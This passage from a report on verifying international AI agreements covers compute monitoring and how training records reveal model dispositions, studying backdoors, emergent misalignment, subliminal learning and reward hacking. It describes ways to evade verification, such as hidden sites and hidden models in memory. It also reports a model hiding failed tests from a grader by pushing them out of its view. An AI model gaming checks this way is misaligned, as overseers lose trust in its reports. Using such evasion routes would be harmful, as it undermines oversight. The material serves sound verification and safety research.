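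An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector reacted the same way to training and to non-AI test programs, such as large matrix multiplications, so an agreement would have to require developers to declare everything their chips do. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other kinds of chip or giving it its own checking procedure.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. The detector raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips would produce about 1,900 an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and the tests used a model with only 168 million weights. Still, a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before accusing anyone. None of these experiments tested a large cluster or tried the hardest disguise from the earlier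 studies on Kimpson's detector.

### Network taps

Chips that train a model together exchange gradients constantly, whereas a server that only runs a finished model mainly receives and sends text. A verifier could therefore also use traffic to tell the two apart, and could restrict that traffic.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, estimates that inference needs little network traffic. In late 2025, Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month on computing power equal to about three million H100s. For a rack of 100 chips, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, per second. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would allow this traffic. The fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes per second. Sending a 10-gigabyte gradient over the limited link would take 28 hours, so a thousand training updates would take more than three years.

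In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also consider limits on connections between chips especially promising, such as groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would not need to see any code. But researchers have already found ways to train with a thousandth of the usual communication or less, so a limit that prevents training today may not do so for long.

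If the data centre is allowed to train models, the verifier needs to know what its chips send each other. Baker and colleagues explain that taps on the connections of individual chips would have to handle about a terabyte per second and fit into proprietary hardware. Taps between servers are easier to install and only have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, but they reveal less. At that rate, one tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the verifier would have to either keep only a random sample or process the data immediately.

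The storage problem is much smaller for inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that the drives to log the tokens of a data centre with 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Those drives would hold 1,260 petabytes, which the servers' traffic would fill in 17 minutes if every eight-chip server sent 100 gigabytes per second.

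*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore draws the monitored boundary differently for inference and training. For inference, it encloses a few hundred chips at a time, so that the heavy traffic stays inside and mostly text and files cross the taps. For training, the boundary would have to enclose up to the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the fast connections inside it. The draft recommends starting with inference.

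### Re-computing declared outputs

Logged traffic is useful only if the verifier can check where it came from. The developer first commits to the weights of the model it says it is running. These should be the final weights from a training transcript the verifier has already checked. The verifier then picks some logged requests at random. A sealed cluster runs the committed model on them and compares its answers with the logged ones.

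If the answers match, the model in service is very probably the one whose training the verifier checked. Without this step, a developer could submit a harmless model for verification and use another. The verifier can also use the re-run to measure how much computing time the declared requests needed and compare this with the servers' capacity.

As with training segments, the number of random checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all the answers came from something else.

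Like training checks, the comparison requires repeatable arithmetic, so the developer has to log details such as how many requests the server processed together. In some mixture-of-experts models, which sub-network handles a request depends on the other requests in the batch, so Baker and colleagues recommend re-running whole batches. They also suggest converting the weights to whole numbers, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order.

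According to the online essay, current prototypes still leave about 1% of the output unexplained. Small numerical differences cause such mismatches on an honest server, but a dishonest one could use the same margin to send out data from hidden work. The author wants to reduce the unexplained share to below 0.01%.

### Checking what is in memory

A server could give correct answers from the declared model while holding a second model in memory. To rule this out, the verifier can have the developer fill the memory with random-looking data, and can then request randomly chosen pieces of it. A server that has kept the data can answer almost immediately, but one that has used the space for something else takes longer because it must fetch the data from elsewhere or generate it again. After the check, the developer reloads the declared model, and anything else that was in memory is gone.

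The check has to cover nearly all the memory. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes, so a one-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of it.

Timing is also difficult. Reading a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, and fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two. The low-trust draft predicts that a carefully placed device will detect the difference, but its author knows of no demonstration over a network.

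The two proposals also disagree about how often a verifier could wipe the servers' memory. The essay calls for a wipe every few minutes, so that a developer would not have time to load a hidden model between wipes. The draft estimates that filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives hours. Unless someone finds a much faster method, servers wiped every few minutes would spend all their time on the check.

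### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

Generating an attempt for reinforcement learning is inference, which takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, compared with 6 for training on the attempt. If a developer generated 16 attempts for each one it trained on, 84% of the computation would be inference.

A chip that runs only inference may therefore be part of a training run. The classifiers would correctly label its work as inference, and the traffic would be mostly text, so a bandwidth limit would have less effect than on pre-training. A state could generate attempts on its declared servers and update the weights at a smaller, hidden site.

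Re-computing the outputs is a better defence. A model in training changes with every update, so its outputs would not match those of the fixed model the developer declared. If the developer declared reinforcement learning, the verifier would re-compute the outputs from the logged checkpoints instead.

The essay's author concludes that current prototypes would barely slow such training. Any one of three improvements would probably make the training impractical with today's algorithms: explaining more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory, wiping memory every few minutes, or reducing unexplained output to below 0.01%. The author first called it an open question whether governments could introduce any of these quickly, but was more hopeful in a later note and expected prototypes of some of them within months.

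The 95% figure comes from a guess about hidden sites. If a state already kept 5% of its chips at such sites, it would gain little by also hiding work on 5% of its declared chips. For a state with a million H100-class chips, 5% would be 50,000. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for 16 training runs the size of Llama 3.1's. The threshold may be sensible for slowing a rival down, but meeting it would not rule out another large training run.

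### Undeclared sites and distributed training

None of these instruments works in a building that the verifier doesn't know about. The essay says that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. It says that computing power will probably be easier to count, but that China could probably move 5% of its chips to secret data centres without anyone noticing.

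Secret sites could be small. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s could repeat Llama 3.1's pre-training in about seven months. They would need perhaps 7 megawatts, no more than many factories use, so satellite images and electricity records might not reveal the site. Several such sites could also train one model together. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on large runs would encourage this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

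They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. The register of chip owners described in the previous section is meant to track them, but it helps much less with chips that a state has already hidden, or with a factory that nobody has found.

Honest developers also spread training over several sites, and an agreement would have to allow or forbid this. In a discussion of the low-trust draft, a reader suggested checking that the hashes of all data leaving one monitored site match the hashes of all data arriving at another. The author replied that the amount of data would be enormous, and suggested tapping randomly chosen links at times the developer couldn't predict.

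People may be the best source of information about a hidden site. Building and running one takes construction workers, electricians, chip suppliers, accountants and guards as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues propose that each state regularly send employees to a building secured by the other side, where they could talk in private. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that their own state couldn't tell who had reported something. Rewards or asylum could encourage people to speak, and paying only for reports that investigators confirm would discourage false ones.

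A state could respond by telling each worker as little as possible and choosing only loyal people. Baker and colleagues don't know whether whistleblower programmes would succeed against this. But even a worker who knew nothing of a secret run might notice that a declaration was false, for example because it left out a building where they had installed the cooling.

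## What training data and objectives reveal about a model's dispositions

Suppose every check in the previous sections succeeds, so the verifier has a complete training transcript it believes and knows of no unexplained chips. It still has to work out how the model will act.

A verifier has good reason to look for a model's dispositions in the training transcript, because they must come from what went into training and the transcript records all of it. The transcript also includes the final checkpoint, so the verifier can run every test that someone with only the finished model could run, and several others.

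Tests of the finished model also have a weakness, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Examining the training data avoids this problem, since a dataset does not change when someone inspects it. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.8. When asked, the model could distinguish real records of use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test changed its behaviour only modestly, so this may not yet matter much, but it expects future models to be better at spotting tests.

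### Hidden behaviours and the data behind them

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had teams search a model for a hidden objective that it had acquired in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such searches. Each is a version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour.

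An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at a behaviour the model had learned, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. With this tool, a second AI model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under test continued them outside its usual role as an assistant. The tool found up to 86.6% of the behaviours learned from documents, but it helped much less with those learned from conversations. Tools for examining the model's internal calculations did worse overall than the best questioning tools.

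None of the tools gave the agent any training data. Its task would probably have been easy if it could have read the data. In the models that learned from conversations, half of the 6,000 conversations demonstrated the behaviour, and the invented documents described it outright. The training against confession would also have been visible, because it used conversations from which a program had removed the confessions. This is about the most favourable case for a verifier, because a real training set is far larger and a dishonest developer would be less blatant. But even training records that did not reveal the behaviour could help an auditor choose a tool, since the best tool depended on how the model had learned the behaviour.

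A verifier might want to infer from a record what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what it is trying to achieve. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

### From data to abilities

The safest conclusions to draw from training data are about a model's abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that rigorously filtering a technical subject out of pre-training data can leave a model deeply ignorant of it. A verified training record would therefore support a claim that the model can't help with a subject, provided the verifier can establish that the subject is missing from the record.

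Researchers can also predict how well a model will do a task it has trained for. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) used properties of each fine-tuning dataset and measurements from a short trial run to predict the finished model's performance. Across more than 1,300 runs on a model with seven billion weights, they predicted performance better than existing methods did, including one that extrapolates from the early part of a run.

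Most abilities are simpler to test in the finished model than to infer from the training record, but the record is a useful check on the test. If a model had been trained on thousands of virology papers and then failed every question on viruses, the verifier would have reason to suspect that it was underperforming on purpose.

### From data to tendencies

Researchers can test whether training data cause a tendency by training several models that differ only in their data. Tice and colleagues did this to find out whether a model trained on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly comes to behave badly itself.

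Researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, which made up about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown or deceiving its developers. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

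| Training data | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added, AI chooses badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added, AI chooses well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them only moved the model's score from slightly below chance (50%) to about chance, and it made no difference in the other scenarios.

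Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained with bad examples now chose badly less often than the ordinary one, so a verifier who had found those examples in the training record and predicted a worse assistant would have been wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to remove. When they added the bad examples late in pre-training instead, some of the harm lasted.

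Even a small amount of data added late in training can affect a model's dispositions. In one variant, 500 million tokens of good examples, less than 0.1% of all the data, were placed in the last billion tokens before post-training. The finished assistant chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when more than ten times as many examples were spread over the whole run. A verifier who re-ran 300 random segments of such a run would have only about a 42% chance of sampling any from that last billion tokens. The verifier would do better to check the end of pre-training much more closely than the rest.

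This is the best causal evidence so far that pre-training data shape how a model acts, but it comes from small models, with one run for each dataset. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning. The test measured which of two actions the model picked, and the model may act differently when working on its own over a long task.

### Forecasting behaviour before training

A verifier will rarely be able to train four models to learn what one dataset does, so it would rather read the data and predict the result. Several groups have measured how well such predictions work for fine-tuning.

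Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This gave them more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular misbehaviour. They scored forecasters partly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the misbehaviour increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading AI models that simply read part of the dataset and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

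A more structured method reached 0.80. It works like this:

1. An AI agent searches the dataset and writes a short report on anything in it that might corrupt a model.
2. A second step scores how coherently the data push towards each kind of misbehaviour. The highest of these scores also serves as a measure of how broadly the data might corrupt the model.
3. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often that misbehaviour arises in general and how often the model already showed it.

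Chen and colleagues tested the method on new datasets and on five models more capable than any they had used to fit the formula, which is close to a verifier's situation. The method was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. But in the original test cases, the misbehaviour increased only 22% of the time. At that rate, about four in ten of the method's warnings would be correct if it were equally accurate for both outcomes. The formula also depended almost entirely on the measure of breadth, so the method is probably better at picking out harmful datasets than at predicting which harm will follow. A verifier could use such a forecast to decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

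Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, examine training data using a model's internal calculations instead of an AI reader. They run the model, before fine-tuning, on each example and record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They average these over the dataset to get *h*. Then they ask the model test questions, adding α*h* to its activations as it answers, where α sets the strength. If training on the data would make the model favour pandas, adding *h* should make it mention pandas more. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list other ways to screen training data using a model's internals, including an earlier technique, persona vectors (2025).

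Wang and colleagues tried this on datasets that seemed unrelated to the preferences they instilled. Keyword searches and GPT-4o had found no sign of those preferences in the data. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter model named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
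| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two predictions were close. The one for Reagan got the direction right but greatly underestimated the change, and the one for New York got the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, which a verifier who did not yet know the outcome could not do. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but every example in the datasets carried the bias, whereas a real dataset would also include examples that did not.

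People also find such predictions hard. Ye and colleagues used automated search to find fine-tuning datasets with unexpected side effects, then asked machine-learning researchers which of eight behaviours each dataset caused. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. When only the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

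A score of 57% is quite encouraging because these datasets were deliberately difficult. However, a verifier would not have a list of eight answers to choose from. When an AI model had to suggest four possible side effects without a list, none matched the real one for 19% of the whole collection.

### From rewards to aims

In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the model's attempts is direct evidence of what the training encouraged. A verifier can read it and look for ways to score well without doing the task.

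In one incident, an AI grader rejected code from Opus 4.8 because some tests were failing. According to Anthropic, the model opened the grading script and decided that the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes that the grader could see. A verifier who found a similar script in a training transcript could notice the grader's size limit and ask whether training had rewarded a model for hiding its failures.

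Records of a model's training attempts can help reveal its dispositions. Anthropic used an AI tool to summarise several hundred thousand of Opus 4.8's training attempts, and researchers read the summaries and some of the originals. In about 0.1% of attempts, the model speculated about ways to satisfy a grader that departed from the task. In some of these, it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. The review found no sign of an unexpected coherent goal. A verifier that drew 3,000 attempts at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one with such speculation, but it would need its own tool to recognise it, since Anthropic's ran on an earlier Claude model.

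Some rewards are not written as code. Developers often train on pairs of answers in which a person or a model has chosen one, and the training rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the others. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to find these differences before training. The method uses a model's internal representations to suggest which concepts distinguish the chosen answers, and people then decide which of those concepts the model should learn. In existing preference data, it found undesirable signals of the kind that can teach a model to flatter its users.

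A verifier can learn from the training data and objectives what the training rewarded, but that alone doesn't justify concluding that the model now pursues the same thing as a goal.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

A verifier may also start from something the model did and try to identify which training data caused it. Researchers call this training-data attribution. The direct method would be to leave out one training example, repeat the training run and see what changed. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced to machine learning in 2017, estimate that change without retraining the model.

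Let *q* be the text the verifier wants to explain, *z* a training example and *n* the number of examples. If the developer had left out *z*, the model's loss on *q* would have changed by about

(1/*n*) ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The two gradients show how training on each text would move the weights. If they point in similar directions, training on *z* also made *q* more likely, so leaving *z* out would raise the loss on *q*. The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and corrects for some directions mattering more than others. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, so every method for language models uses an approximation.

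Computing the loss gradient ∇L(*z*) for every training example *z* takes about as much computation as one pass of training. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 27 million chip-hours, although the results of one pass could help answer many questions. In practice, a verifier would first select likely documents and score only those.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from a text and look for the training examples that influenced it. They train the finished model slightly towards the text, and separately away from it, then find the training examples whose loss changes most. This needs no gradients for the training data, but each new text requires another pass through that data. They still call attribution a fundamental open problem.

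A high influence score is not proof, since a document might score highly because it shares a style or format with the text in question. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on language models' pre-training data did not check whether the high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Rival states would therefore have to agree on a method before either saw any results.

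### Experiments that need the record

A verifier with the checkpoints can find out when a behaviour appeared by giving each one the same test. It can then examine the training data used between the last checkpoint without the behaviour and the first one with it. It can also compare the models before and after post-training. *TuCo* (2025) uses the pre-trained model to measure how much fine-tuning contributed to a particular response. This could show whether a refusal to help with a cyberattack came from fine-tuning.

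Retraining a model without some of its data gives stronger evidence of what that data caused. Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour, so it left this training out of Opus 4.8. In a simulated shop run by the testing company Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 did not show Opus 4.7's dishonesty, but it made less money because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic doesn't report a controlled comparison, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Still, the case suggests that the same data can teach both an ability and an unwanted tendency.

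The compute needed for such experiments varies enormously. The table gives rough figures for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The tests are Tice and colleagues' 4,174 scenarios in their eight formats, assuming 300 tokens each.

| Experiment | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Testing 100 checkpoints | 570 |
| Repeating the last billion tokens of pre-training without certain documents | 1,700 |
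| Repeating all of pre-training without certain documents | 27 million |

At $2 per chip-hour, these would cost about $1,100, $3,400 and $53 million. Repeating part of pre-training would also mean repeating the post-training that followed.

A rival could run the first two in a trusted cluster of the kind Shavit proposed, which would release only the scores. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need three years to repeat all of pre-training, but it could instead train two small models on part of the prover's data, one with the suspicious documents and one without. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours for each of their models, so a pair that size would take less than two days. Nobody has established how well results from models of that size predict the behaviour of a model 60 times larger.

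Reading reward code takes almost no computation, but keeping the code confidential is harder. A human inspector who reads a rival's grading program will remember how it works. An AI model inside the cluster could instead read the program and answer a few agreed questions, and it could review training attempts and fine-tuning data in the same way. Both sides would have to accept that model and hold its weights. Chen and colleagues used an agent running on GPT-5 to read datasets. OpenAI does not share GPT-5's weights, so a Chinese developer would have to send its data to an American company to use that agent. Attribution can also expose confidential data, because a useful result has to identify the documents that mattered. The cluster might report only their general subject.

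Chen and colleagues also mention Plan A, a 2026 proposal under which developers would publish their training data but keep their weights private. Anyone could then try to forecast a model's behavior without needing a sealed cluster. But a rival with enough chips could also train on the data, and a state that sees its data as an important advantage would probably refuse to publish it.

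## What a complete training record leaves undetermined

A complete training record determines the model in the sense that it contains the final weights, but nobody can calculate from the data and objectives how those weights will act in untested situations. The forecasts described in the previous section were often wrong even about short fine-tuning runs, and experiments published since 2025 help explain why.

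### Narrow data with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. When they asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. A version trained on secure code did not do this.

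Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions Betley's group had picked out afterwards as interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions the group had registered in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds. They then compared how the insecure-code and secure-code versions completed 240 unfinished sentences.

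GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion weights. The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and was no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code, but by the end it was much more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping early. A verifier can't control when a rival stops training, but it can test the checkpoints in the transcript to see whether a narrow dataset caused broader misalignment.

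Data that look harmless can also have broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers users rated worst made the models broadly misaligned, and the answers rated best did so to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues found that a 14-billion-weight model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.8% to 45.4% after training on insecure code, but to 47.9% after training on secure code. A verifier who had read both datasets would probably have expected the insecure code to raise the rate more. These differences are small, though, and the model was smaller than any in which Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment.

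Some of the effect is predictable. Zhang and Weckauff's group used models' internal activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how well the fine-tuned models would answer each question. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. That would help a verifier decide which questions to worry about, but it leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

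Developers usually dilute any bad data with far more good data, and may add further training to correct the model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this can hide the problem instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip.

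In another test, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct still responded badly to programming cues.

These results are a stronger argument against relying on tests alone than against reading the record. A verifier who had only the finished model would have little reason to ask it about fishing, but seeing the recipes would provide one. But a frontier training set contains far more possible cues than anyone could test, so the verifier would have to concentrate on the data that looked most suspicious.

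### Traits hidden in meaningless data

Some data give a reader nothing to be suspicious of. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that have no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment as follows:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
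2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues did this with 10,000 lists and Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) say in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard auditing of the data would miss such a signal.

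Nief and colleagues nevertheless consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of just LoRA's small added matrices. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A student trained with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same identity, but in only 0.9% when the test prompt identified it as Qwen.

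Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this account in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between different models, though usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median rise in those cases.

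| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The two groups used different models, so each group's findings may be right for the model it tested. Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,500 times as many weights as Pythia-160M, and a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a willingness to sabotage. The results are a reason to doubt that a dataset is safe just because nobody found anything wrong with it, but they don't show that a state could reliably plant a complex trait this way.

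A complete record also shows where the data came from. If another model (the teacher) generated the data, the verifier can test the teacher for unwanted traits and ask for its training transcript. The verifier may need both, because testing the teacher may not show how strongly it passes on a trait. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers became about equally biased, but those that had read the statements at the end passed on much more of the bias. If the teacher belongs to another company, the prover may not have its transcript.

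The signal may also be partly visible. In the Pythia models, numbers drawn at random to match how often each appeared in the teacher's output still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. An unusual mix of numbers could therefore be a warning sign, at least in such simple data. Hadley and Gultepe created biased teachers by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the models' activations. Gradients computed on the teachers' data correlated with that vector, so a verifier might be able to check data for a trait it already suspected.

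### One objective, several outcomes

Training scores a model only on its outputs for the training examples. If two rules give the same output on every example, they have the same loss, so the data and the objective don't show which one the model has learned.

Goal misgeneralisation is a form of this problem in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal once circumstances change. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. A verifier who read the reward program would have found only a reward for reaching the coin.

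The rule a model learns can depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

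The researchers then tested whether the models recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Some models had apparently learned something about grammar, while others mainly checked whether the two sentences used the same words. Scores on most of the other tests varied much less, so the data determined much of what the models learned. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the two kinds of model lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. The difference is therefore detectable in the weights, at least when models of both kinds are available for comparison.

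Seeds may still matter in much larger models. Three of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed significant emergent misalignment with one seed but not with the other. In Llama-3.1-70B, training on insecure code lowered the alignment score by 2.06 points on a 10-point scale with one seed and by 0.99 with the other, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Two seeds are too few to separate a real difference from noise, but these results do show that a single run is an unreliable guide.

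A complete transcript includes the seed, so the verifier at least knows which of the possible models it has and can test that one. Variation between seeds causes more trouble if the verifier trains two small models, one with some suspicious documents and one without. A difference between them might be due to chance, so the verifier would have to repeat both training runs with several seeds.

Honest records can also allow deliberate selection. A developer could run the same fine-tuning with 100 seeds and keep a model with the disposition it wanted. If one seed in 20 produced that disposition, the developer would have a 99% chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data, but this does not prevent selection because the developer may choose a number that changes the seed. If the verifier supplied that number after the developer had committed to the data, the developer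 would get only one seed.

### How the developer frames a reward

The description of a task can change what a model learns from it, even if the task and the reward stay the same. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the system prompt during training described such cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but did not become misaligned more broadly.

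In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got the same result with Llama-3.3-70B. They rewarded the model for passing the tests on 103 programming problems, but the tests were incorrect, so correct code would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for example by stopping the program before the tests ran. After 24 training steps, nearly all attempts in the successful runs were cheating. Models without the special prompt had become more misaligned, while those with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite a team at the UK AI Security Institute that saw no measurable benefit from such prompts.

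Before the reinforcement learning began, the researchers also trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

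A verifier who read those documents would have expected them to have the same effect as the prompt, and asking the model for its opinion would have seemed to confirm this. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misbehaviour instead of breaking it. Documents that created a new link between cheating and a particular approach to ethics did have the intended effect. The experiment used one model and a small set of tasks, so the explanation is tentative.

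A complete transcript would include the prompt, the documents, the reward program and the model's attempts. A verifier who saw the model cheat on nearly every task would be right to raise an alarm, but could not tell from the cheating alone how far the damage went. Even the models trained with the prompt should be tested further. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that such a model rarely misbehaves by default, but that an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brings the behaviour back. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, harmless instructions that resembled the training prompt could also bring it back, as could instructions with the opposite meaning.

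### Causes too small for a sample

A few hundred documents can change how a model acts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

If the developer had declared those documents, a verifier who read a random 1% of the data would have a 92% chance of reading at least one, but would probably not notice it. If the other documents were of similar length, the sample would contain about 1.5 million of them and only two or three of the 250. An automated reader that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000 would produce about 150 false alarms.

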